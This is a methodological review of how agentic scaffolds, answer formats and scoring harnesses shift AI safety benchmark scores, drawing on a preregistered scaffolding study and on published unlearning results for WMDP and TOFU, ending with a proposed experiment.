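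## A preregistered experiment on safety benchmarks

In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model with the same prompting method, but each got a different result. They traced the disagreement to how their programs read the answers and to limits on answer length. Gringras, a medical doctor who was new to the field, writes in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) that this episode led him to measure how much such choices affect safety scores.

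His paper, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), borrows much of its design from clinical trials. He registered his hypotheses and main tests before collecting data. None of the models had gone through unlearning, but the experiment varies the model, the benchmark and the code around the model separately, which few comparisons do. The 1 October 2026 version corrects several figures from the first version, some by a wide margin.

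### Six models, four benchmarks, four setups

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The last column gives the average percentage of safe answers when he called the models directly.

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as a safe answer | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct option, which is "unknown" if the text doesn't settle the question | 90.8 |
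| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option among common misconceptions | 83.5 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones | 74.5 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An option that doesn't just echo the user's stated opinion | 33.8 |

These are very different ideas of safety. On the refusal benchmark, a model that never refused would score 75%, slightly above the models' average.

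Each model answered the questions in four setups. One was a single direct call. The other three used a scaffold, which is code that calls a model several times, splits up its task or gives it tools:

- With ReAct, the model can alternate between reasoning and using a calculator, a notepad or a text search of the prompt.
- With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the draft answer, and the model may then revise it once.
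- With map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate "worker" call, and combines the results in a final call.

The full design gives 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left 60,112. A program extracted the chosen option from 80.7% of these. The rest all came from the refusal benchmark. Gringras removed text from them that might reveal the model or scaffold, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then graded them.

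Gringras also chose an equivalence margin of 2 pp, which he considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. With 60,000 responses, a significance test can detect effects too small to matter, and a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, as with TOFU's forget quality. He therefore called two setups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lay between −2 and +2 pp.

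### Averages that cancel

Across all four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The changes for ReAct and the critic were statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

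The results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring. This table shows the change from direct calls in percentage points, counting only questions that a model answered in both setups.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

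The critic's average is close to zero because a large loss on BBQ offsets gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. A researcher would have called the critic harmful after running only BBQ but helpful after running only TruthfulQA. Only four of the 12 changes in the table meet the 2 pp equivalence standard: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and the critic on refusals.

Another explanation for ReAct's small average effect is that about three quarters of the runs with the necessary records were a single model call with a longer prompt. The scaffold calls the model again only if the model uses a tool, which happened in 3,517 of those 14,441 runs. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about agents that search the web or run programs.

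Gringras also tested whether the wording inside a scaffold affects accuracy. He kept a chain of four calls fixed and changed only its instructions, using 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The most forceful instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 pp for Opus and 22.0 pp for Mistral. The most forceful instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 18.7 pp for Llama 4.

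Most of the loss on BBQ came from questions whose text contained the answer. On those questions, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, so the models were overcorrecting for bias and abandoning correct answers. Describing the setting only as "multi-agent" therefore omits details that can change the result by more than 20 percentage points.

### The options that map-reduce dropped

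Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and Gringras suspected that the scaffold was removing part of the question. Suppose a question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, with options that include "it passes through you" and "it stays in your stomach for seven years". The model might turn this into a sub-question about how the body digests gum. The worker call would answer that sub-question without seeing the options, and the final call would have to match that answer to an option letter.

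Gringras checked three samples of the worker prompts and found option labels in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125. The final call still had the complete question, so the damage must have come through the workers' answers. Results on the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options, improved under map-reduce.

To test the explanation, he added the options to every worker prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The share of the loss that this recovers is

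recovery = (score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score).

In the first version's results, Opus scored 89.0% with direct calls, 75.0% with map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored, so restoring them recovered 12.5 of the 14.0 points lost, or 89%. For GPT-5.2, the scores were 82.2%, 67.7% and 73.5%, a recovery of 40%. Recovery for DeepSeek and Mistral fell between these two. Llama 4 had lost little under map-reduce, and its score dropped a further 3.3 pp when the options were restored.

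Gringras has since rerun this test with 200 questions per model and a single extraction program for all setups. The October version no longer estimates how much harm would remain without the format problem. The test covers only BBQ and TruthfulQA, so it can't show how much of the 7.3 pp average over four benchmarks is due to missing options and how much to worse reasoning.

A small comparison supports this. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 percentage points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold. It fell only 4 points with a version from the popular toolkit LangChain that also gives the workers the original question.

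One argument from the first version turned out to be flawed. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that scaffold effects vanished when the answer format stayed the same, and treats this as proof that the answer format explained the scaffold finding. But the map-reduce condition in that experiment sent the full question, including any options, to every call, so it couldn't show what removing the options does.

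Missing options probably explain much of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA for most models. They can't be the full explanation, because a control set of two-option questions about AI systems showed almost no average loss under map-reduce, even though 30.9% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Perhaps removing the options from a yes-or-no question has little effect on average scores, since the wording already implies them.

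Under map-reduce, the program could not find an answer in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. Excluding unreadable responses shrinks Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

### The same questions with and without options

The map-reduce result led Gringras to test answer format directly. He gave five models 220 questions, both with answer options and as open questions, in each of two setups, for a total of 4,400 responses. The scores are percentages of safe or correct answers.

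| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The drop on MMLU makes sense because a model can recognize a correct option that it wouldn't have produced unaided. On sycophancy, an open question lets the model give a balanced reply without taking a side, whereas a multiple-choice question forces it to choose.

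The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, while Opus was the least sycophantic in open-ended answers. The format added 2.9 pp to GPT-5.2's score and 32.9 pp to Opus's.

However, the two formats also used different scoring. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open ones. The 19.6 pp gap on sycophancy could come from what the models wrote, from the judge scoring noncommittal replies leniently, or from both. The gap therefore reflects the whole protocol, and doesn't measure how much safer a model becomes when the answer options are removed.

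Gringras initially argued that a lenient judge would have raised the two control scores as well. The MMLU result is evidence against a judge that is lenient about everything, but a judge can be strict about facts and lenient about opinions, and this one had different instructions for each benchmark. The factual control has only ten questions, which is too few to support the argument. Its difference of 1.0 pp is one answer in 100, and if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to +11 pp.

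Other checks on the judge were limited. A model found no overly lenient verdicts among 30 open-ended BBQ answers, but no person marked the open-ended answers blind. In another check, GPT-5.2 agreed with the scoring of 179 out of 198 responses, but those responses came from the main experiment. Using one judge to mark the replies in both formats, and having people check a sample, would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring.

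The BBQ result also changed a great deal between versions. The first version reported 83.0% for multiple choice and 99.2% for open-ended answers, a gap of 16.2 pp. The October version raised the multiple-choice score by 11.3 pp and left the open-ended score unchanged, which reduced the gap to 4.9 pp.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that format affects measured bias. It tested three smaller models on modified BBQ questions about gender. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when it had to choose an option and the least biased when it could answer freely. This reversal was larger than the effects of reordering the answers or asking for reasoning. But the scoring of free answers was sometimes overcautious, which may have understated the models' bias. The study supports Gringras's finding about rankings but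 shares its main weakness.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

On average, map-reduce changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 pp. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
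| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 percentage points with direct calls to 2.4 with map-reduce. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the scaffold had no effect on sycophancy.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. Each sycophancy question begins with a description of the user, and if a sub-question repeats the user's politics or values, the worker has something to agree with. Opus repeated such details in 50.4% of cases and Llama 4 in 25.8%. When Opus repeated them, it resisted the user's view in only 18.7% of cases. When it didn't, it resisted in 46.0%, which is close to its score with direct calls.

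This fits the results for Opus, but he did this analysis afterwards and used simple text patterns to find the details. The questions that led Opus to mention a user's politics may also have been the ones that most strongly invited agreement. A better test would be to remove those details from the sub-questions and run the final step again.

### Keywords, pronouns and the last letter

An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, although the registered plan called for a judge model. Gringras compared the two methods on 11,622 responses and found poor agreement (Cohen's κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

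With keyword scoring, for example, DeepSeek seemed to become 14.2 pp softer on borderline requests, but with the judge, the change was 3.6 pp in the other direction. Keywords flagged apparent information leaks in 39.3% of worker calls (160 of 407), while the judge flagged them in 4.4% (18 of 407). The finding that held with both methods was that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, by 15.3 pp with keywords and 13.7 pp with the judge.

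The judge can also be wrong, but a second model, Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of the 3,451 judgments in the final comparison. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a related case, in which a preregistered effect appeared with the scorer named in the plan but vanished when researchers scored the same experiment against the ground truth. Preregistering a scorer prevents researchers from choosing a convenient one later, but it doesn't ensure that the scorer is accurate.

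Extracting the chosen letter from a response can cause errors just as large. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, Gringras's program looked for any capital letter standing alone, so it read the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. One toolkit tended to give long replies and another single letters, so the error inflated the gap between them to 48 pp. Fixing the rule reduced the gap to 15 pp. He found the mistake by reading the raw responses.

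The main experiment did not have this bug, but its extraction rule also affected scores. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. Taking the last valid answer in its response instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy in one test from 76.7% to 93.0%. No scaffold changed the average score of any of the six models by that much.

### What the variance shares mean

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the 60,112 safe-or-unsafe marks, while the choice of scaffold explains 0.5%.

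A scaffold can matter even when scaffold choice explains little of the variance, as map-reduce shows by causing an extra failure in every 14 questions. For a mark that is either 0 or 1, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of safe answers. The four setups' scores of 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6% average about 73.7%, so the total variance is about 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The variance between the four scores is about 0.00086, which is 0.4% of the total and close to the published share.

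The share is small partly because it depends on the square of the difference between group scores. Two equally large groups with scores of 75% and 25% differ by 50 percentage points, and the grouping explains 25% of the variance. If the scores are 55% and 45%, the difference is one fifth as large and the grouping explains only 1%. Most of the remaining variance comes from the yes-or-no outcomes of individual questions.

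The scaffold's share of the variance shrinks further when its effects on different models cancel out. If a scaffold lowers one model's score by 17 pp and raises another's by 17 pp, its main effect is zero. These changes count instead as interactions, which are effects that depend on the combination of scaffold and model, or of all three factors. In the published breakdown, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains 1.5% of the variance, about three times as much as the scaffold alone. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA accuracy differed by 47.5 pp between its best and worst setups, which can't be inferred from the scaffold's 0.5% share.

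The benchmark's larger share is also less meaningful than it looks. Much of it arises because models pass about 90% of the BBQ questions but 34% of the sycophancy questions with direct calls. A harder set of bias questions would change the share even if the models and scaffolds stayed the same.

### Can one number rank the models?

A developer might still average everything into one safety score. Gringras estimated how reliable such an average would be with a generalizability coefficient,

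G = variance of true differences between models / (that variance + error variance).

Here a model's true score is its average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds an evaluator might have picked, and the error comes from using only four of each. A G of 1 means that another selection would rank the models in the same order, while a G of 0 means that the ranking depends only on which benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator picked.

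The estimate was 0.251. The true variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 pp. Solving the formula for the error gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 pp, so a typical difference between models is smaller than the error from the choice of tests.

But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with a useless average and with a very good one. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models. Gemini was left out because it had no valid sycophancy scores. The estimate also varies with the data and method used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing scores, and 0.00 on the data before the exclusions.

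Gringras reported that last value in the first version and concluded that reporting separate scores was mathematically necessary. The corrected result supports the weaker claim that four benchmarks and five models are not enough to show that a single score is reliable. Gringras estimates that even 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues also consider aggregated safety scores hard to trust, but partly for a different reason: they find that benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. In Gringras's data, the largest source of random variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because Gringras chose four benchmarks that measure distinct properties, while a larger collection may contain several tests of the same property.

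### Limits and later work

Gringras is the only author, and he built most of the testing code with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Choices about prompts or answer extraction could have favored Opus without his noticing. When he left Opus out, the loss from map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 percentage points but remained highly significant, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. The map-reduce result therefore doesn't depend on Opus's scores, but code built with another model might have produced different scores.

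The first set of questions for the sycophancy test turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras added proper sycophancy questions through an addendum to the registration and kept the original set as a control. An earlier Claude model wrote the replacement questions, which might raise or lower Opus's score. The format study was exploratory, although he fixed its design before collecting the data. He had planned to use new questions for the test of scaffold wording, but all 600 also appear in the main experiment.

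A configuration error limited every response to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 with scaffolds. On the refusal benchmark, 695 of the 1,656 Gemini responses with detailed records reached at least 1,000 tokens in the final call, so the limit may have cut off many of them. Gemini's refusal scores are therefore less trustworthy than those of GPT-5.2, which came that close to the limit in only 30 of 1,784 responses.

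Gringras asked for a replication with code built on a different model, but later studies have taken up related questions instead. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled comparison of scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks. It measures capability, so it can't confirm the safety results.

The work closest to unlearning is *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which points out that Gringras compared formats only on stand-ins such as bias and sycophancy, not on hazardous knowledge. It tests models on WMDP and links their tendency to commit to an answer letter with the suppression of refusals they give when answering freely. A WMDP score can therefore show what a model knows but reveal little about whether it would give a user that information in an open-ended answer.

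## How much of the variation between published unlearning results comes from the harness

Gringras ran almost every combination of model, benchmark and scaffold, so he could estimate how much of the variation in his safety scores came from each. No published study seems to have done the same for unlearning methods and harnesses. A rough estimate is still possible from papers that report the same method on the same model and from experiments that scored one set of checkpoints in several ways.

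### Shifts and interactions

Adding run-to-run noise to the earlier formula for a score gives

score = q(m) + a(h) + d(m, h) + ε,

with q for the method, a for the harness's common shift, d for their interaction and ε for the deviation in one run. If the four parts vary independently, their variances add up:

var(score) = var(q) + var(a) + var(d) + var(ε).

The harness's share is (var(a) + var(d)) divided by the total variance. The invented accuracies below show why the split between those two terms matters. They are percentages of forget questions answered correctly, so lower is better.

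| | Shift only, harness 1 | Shift only, harness 2 | Interaction, harness 1 | Interaction, harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 46 |
| Method B | 36 | 46 | 36 | 40 |

On the left, A beats B by 6 points under both harnesses. On the right, A wins by 6 points under harness 1 and loses by 6 under harness 2. Yet the four scores have a variance of 34 on both sides, and 25 of that (74%) comes from the average difference between the harnesses. On the left, the other 9 comes from the average difference between the methods, and on the right, it comes from the interaction between method and harness.

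So the ratio of var(d) to var(q) is more useful for judging whether a ranking is reliable than the harness's share of the variance, which isn't enough by itself, because a(h) cancels when one harness tests every method.

### RMU on Zephyr-7B in five papers

The later version of the WMDP paper, in which Li and colleagues replaced CUT with RMU, reports that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Three other papers give a score for the same method, model and subject: *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026). A fifth paper, *RA²* (2026), gives only an average over WMDP subjects.

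| Paper | Original model | After RMU | How the paper got its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 63.7 | 31.2 | Zero-shot prompt, most probable of the four letters, lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.2 |
| Doshi and Stickland | 66.3 | 14.6 | Questions without an answer apparently count as wrong |
| Jang and colleagues | 66.5 | about 30 | The next token must be a letter, and any other output earns 25% |
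| Ataee and Triantafillou | 64.5 | 27.4 | Multiple-choice accuracy, on a model they unlearned themselves |
| *RA²* | – | 27.0 | Average over WMDP subjects |

Doshi and Stickland's score of 14.6% is the outlier, well below the rate for guessing. They also report 39.1% accuracy on the questions that the model answered, which implies that it answered about 37% of all the questions (14.6 / 39.1). Jang and colleagues published a score 15 points higher, even though their RMU model behaved almost the same way, with 40% of its outputs in the right format and about 40% of those correct.

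The rule for unusable replies accounts for the gap. If each of the 63% of questions without an answer earned 25% credit, the score would rise from 14.6% to about 30% (14.6 + 0.63 × 25). Li and colleagues' letter scoring has a similar effect because it forces a choice even when the model would have written something else.

This rule can also reverse a ranking. Jang and colleagues tested ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method, on the same base model. About 90% of its answers were in the right format, with an accuracy of around 30%. Applying three counting rules to these rounded figures gives the following percentages.

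| Outputs that aren't a letter | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| count as wrong | 16 | 27 |
| earn 25% | 31 | 29.5 |
| don't count at all | 40 | 30 |

RMU looks 11 points better under one rule and 10 points worse under another, with the same weights, prompts and outputs. Rounding is too small to explain the reversal.

The original Zephyr-7B is a useful control because its weights are the same in every paper. Its accuracy ranges from 63.7% to 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, across *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which reports 64.7%, and the four other papers with a figure for it. Tuning and training seeds can't explain these differences, so they must come from the harness, the version of the questions or numerical rounding. On this evidence, a typical change of harness shifts an intact model's accuracy by about a point, whereas a different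 rule for unusable replies can shift an RMU model's accuracy by 15. Testing a harness on the original model is therefore a poor check on how it will score an unlearned one.

### One method across papers, many methods within one

Ataee and Triantafillou ran twelve unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and got biosecurity scores from 24.0% to 65.4%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Li and colleagues reported scores for four methods that span 28 points, including 59.5% for LLMU, 50.2% for SSD and 43.8% for SCRUB. The WMDP averages of the eleven methods in *RA²* span 29 points.

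By comparison, the four biosecurity scores for RMU span 16.6 points, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Without the 14.6% score, the other three span 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the harness caused all of this variation between papers, its share would be the variance between papers divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between methods. The table uses all twelve methods of Ataee and Triantafillou, then only the six that scored below 30%.

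| Methods compared | Variance between methods | Share with a variance between papers of 3.8 (without the 14.6%) | Share with a variance of 58 (all four scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 287 | 1% | 17% |
| The six below 30% | 2.9 | 57% | 95% |

Most of the variance among the twelve methods comes from some of them lowering the model's score while others barely changed it. ATU, for example, left the model at 65.4%, slightly above its original score. No ordinary harness difference would bring ATU's score close to RMU's. The six methods below 30% are within 3.9 points of one another, and in that group the differences between papers are at least as large as the differences between methods.

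Four of those six had also fallen to about 25% on MMLU, so a developer would reject them whatever their WMDP score. The other two, RMU and RSV, scored 27.4% and 27.9% on WMDP. RMU's half-point lead is smaller than the variation in published scores for the original model before unlearning.

These shares come from very few papers. With three scores, even if they follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. The contrast between the table's two rows is more reliable than any single percentage.

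### NPO on TOFU's 10% forget set

Papers report NPO on TOFU at least as often as RMU on WMDP, but the NPO scores are much harder to compare. The table gives five papers' results on the 10% forget set. Three of the papers used Llama-3.2-1B and two used Llama-2-7B.

| Paper | Base model | Setup | NPO | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Tuned, OpenUnlearning code | Memorization score 0.52 (higher means less remembered) | 0.31 |
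| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | A judge reads one greedy answer | 19.0% of answers leak | 8.3% |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | One fixed setting, OpenUnlearning code | 19% of new content words, on retained questions | – |
| *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* | Llama-2-7B | Trained with a small adapter (LoRA, rank 32) | ROUGE-L 0.23, answer probability 0.28 | 0.40 and 0.15 |
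| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Tuned, then mixed with the original weights | Extraction strength 0.37 | – |

No two rows use the same measure, so a standard deviation across them would be meaningless. Comparison with the retain models can still indicate whether NPO leaves more or less knowledge than a model that never saw the data would have. For the same base model and forget set, Dorna and colleagues' scores suggest that it leaves less, while Reisizadeh and colleagues' scores suggest that it leaves more.

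The NPO models themselves may differ, since the teams trained them separately. But the choice of measure is enough to produce such a disagreement. For the single NPO checkpoint in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, ROUGE-L is 0.23, well below the retain model's 0.40, and the probability of the correct answer is 0.28, well above the retain model's 0.15. The target model scores 0.99 on both. On the scale from retain model to target model, the remaining share of the knowledge is

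by ROUGE-L: (0.23 − 0.40) / (0.99 − 0.40) = −29%,
by probability: (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.99 − 0.15) = 15%.

A paper would report that NPO had forgotten too much if it used only ROUGE-L, and too little if it used only probability. The checkpoint's forget quality is 0.0005, which confirms that it doesn't match the retain model but doesn't show in which direction it differs.

Copied results can also make published scores seem to agree more than they do. *MEOW* (2024), for example, takes its TOFU results for Llama-2-7B-Chat from an earlier paper by Ji and colleagues, so a survey that included both papers would count the same run twice.

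Newer papers present their results in more varied ways. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) plots a curve of trade-offs between forgetting and utility for each method. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses paraphrased questions, a judge and worst-case scoring, while *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by an aggregate score. Each choice is defensible, and a curve contains more information than a point, but readers can't convert one kind of result into another without the models' answers.

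### What else differs between papers

The spread between papers is an upper limit on the effect of their harnesses, because the papers also trained different models. RMU's training data can matter more than anything in the table. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran RMU with several forget sets and tuned it separately for each. Llama-3-8B scored 27.8% on the biosecurity questions after unlearning with the WMDP team's biology papers, and 71.2%, the same as before unlearning, with texts that GPT-4o-mini had written from a simple keyword prompt. The corresponding scores for Mistral-7B were 30.9% and 45.7%.

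Training settings may not suit every model either. In the experiments of Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 27.4% but left Qwen3-32B at 83.0%, slightly above its original 81.5%. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant, Adaptive RMU, on Zephyr and other models. When Ataee and Triantafillou used it, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 26.9%, but Zephyr-7B stayed at 63.9%. A training problem is a more likely explanation for that last figure than a faulty harness, because RMU produced a low score on Zephyr-7B in the same experiments.

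Scores can also change between versions of a benchmark. According to the WMDP project's notes, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team corrected the cybersecurity questions in March 2024 because of a problem with the random order of the options. The older methods' scores also changed between the two versions of the paper. On biosecurity, SCRUB's accuracy fell by 1.4 points and SSD's by 5.0, while LLMU's stayed the same. If the team tested the same three checkpoints both times, revising the question set changed scores by up to 5 points, depending on the method. If it retrained them, some of the change is run-to-run noise.

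That noise can be large. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trained five TOFU target models from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with different seeds and unlearned the 1% forget set from each. For gradient ascent, results from individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible utility and forget quality. The choice of data to forget can have a similar effect. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GradDiff beat NPO on some forget samples but could lose to it on others, which reflects a real interaction between method and data.

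The upper limit applies only to the harnesses these papers used. Several teams use lm-evaluation-harness or copy an earlier setup, so the published scores vary less than they would if each team had made its own reasonable choices. A chat template and answer extraction raised TAR's score from about 25% to above 45%, an increase larger than the whole spread for RMU. Errors can also cancel, since a more thoroughly unlearned checkpoint scored with a more generous rule could produce exactly the published average.

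### Shares from the same checkpoints

Scoring one set of checkpoints in several ways avoids most of these problems. Earlier sections gave enough numbers from three studies that did this to split the variance in their scores, as in the invented example, and the counting rules for RMU and ELM provide another case. The columns show shares of the variance in the table of scores, except the last, which divides the interaction by the variance between methods.

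| What changes in the harness | Methods | Common shift | Interaction | Interaction / methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L or worst-case judge (Singh and colleagues, 6 methods) | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.06 |
| Four question formats, with retain-set losses subtracted (Ye and colleagues, 4 methods) | 48% | 39% | 13% | 0.27 |
| The same four formats, without the subtraction | 6% | 83% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Aggregate with or without privacy (Dorna and colleagues, 8 methods) | 18% | 38% | 44% | 2.4 |
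| Three rules for unusable outputs (Jang and colleagues, 2 methods) | 0% | 63% | 37% | very large |

Where the value in the last column is well below 1, the methods kept the same or nearly the same order under every version of the harness. Where it is 2 or more, the top-ranked method changed. The rank correlation of −0.63 between the aggregate with and without privacy reflects the same instability.

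In the two rows for Ye and colleagues, subtracting the damage to retained knowledge from the score raises the methods' share of the variation from 6% to 48%. So part of an apparent harness effect can disappear when the score measures what it is meant to measure.

These shares depend on which models are compared. The methods share in the last row is zero because RMU and ELM happen to have almost the same average over the three rules. Adding the original Zephyr-7B, which scores about 66% under all three, would cut the harness's combined share from nearly 100% to about 10%. The 0.5% that Gringras found for scaffolds isn't comparable with these figures because he calculated it from individual yes-or-no marks.

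The studies probably overstate the typical effect, because most were designed to show that a scoring choice matters and so compared very different choices. Similar scorers can agree well. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with open-ended WMDP answers, scored by two models that decide whether one text implies another and by GPT-4o-mini as a judge. All three scorers gave the same broad pattern, in which some methods left almost no knowledge, RMU left an intermediate amount, and ELM left much more. By contrast, RMU and ELM tied at about 30% on multiple-choice questions with Zephyr, although the change of base model may also have contributed to the difference.

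The evidence is consistent with the harness accounting for anywhere from about 1% to nearly all of the variance, depending mainly on how similarly the methods perform. When a comparison includes methods that barely unlearn, ordinary differences in multiple-choice scoring probably account for less than a fifth of the variance. When all the methods reach the guessing rate, half or more is plausible. For TOFU, the published scores don't support an estimate of the harness's share across papers. The choice of aggregate and measure can change how methods rank on TOFU, but nobody knows how often it has changed a paper's conclusion.

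### An experiment that would settle it

The closest existing design is in Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They ran LLMU with three unlearning seeds, generated answers three times and had three judges mark them. The loss of knowledge close to the forget set remained statistically significant (p ≤ 0.016). But because this experiment covered only one method, it can't show whether the judges would have ranked several methods differently.

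A full answer needs every method under every harness, with repeated training. TOFU is the best place to start because retain models are cheap. One workable version would use Llama-3.2-1B and the 10% forget set, with these parts:

- five target models and five matching retain models, each pair with its own training seed
- eight unlearning methods, each run twice on every target model, which gives 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 unlearned models
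- twelve harnesses, from two prompts (bare text or chat template), two wordings (original or paraphrased) and three scorers (ROUGE-L, extraction strength or a judge)

Scoring the 80 unlearned models and 10 reference models under all twelve harnesses gives 90 × 12 = 1,080 scores. The prompts and wordings make only four combinations, so 90 × 4 = 360 sets of generated answers are enough for both ROUGE-L and the judge. Each score should then be rescaled so that the endpoints are the scores of the retain and target models with the same training seed, under the same harness. Otherwise, part of the measured harness effect would come from the different units of the three scorers.

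Tuning has to happen first and on separate models. Trying twenty settings for each method on a sixth target model would add 160 unlearning runs. With the sixth retain model, the total is 12 fine-tuning runs and 240 unlearning runs. The experimenters should fix the rule for choosing a setting before seeing any results. Saving the 160 tuning checkpoints and scoring them under all twelve harnesses would add 1,920 scores but no training, and would show how often changing the harness changes which model is chosen to represent a method.

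The interaction between method and harness would be estimated most precisely. With eight methods and twelve harnesses, it has 7 × 11 = 77 degrees of freedom, so under the usual normal assumptions a 95% interval for its standard deviation would run from about 0.86 to 1.19 times the estimate. The interval for the standard deviation between methods would be much wider, from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate, because there are only eight methods. Adding methods would narrow that interval more than adding harnesses or seeds.

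A smaller version could use the checkpoints that Dorna and colleagues released. Scoring one checkpoint for each of their eight methods under the twelve harnesses would take no training and only 96 evaluations, plus those for the reference models. It couldn't separate a method's effect from random variation between training runs, but it would show whether ordinary changes to prompts and scorers reorder the methods as much as dropping the privacy score did.

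## Reproducibility practices from other empirical fields

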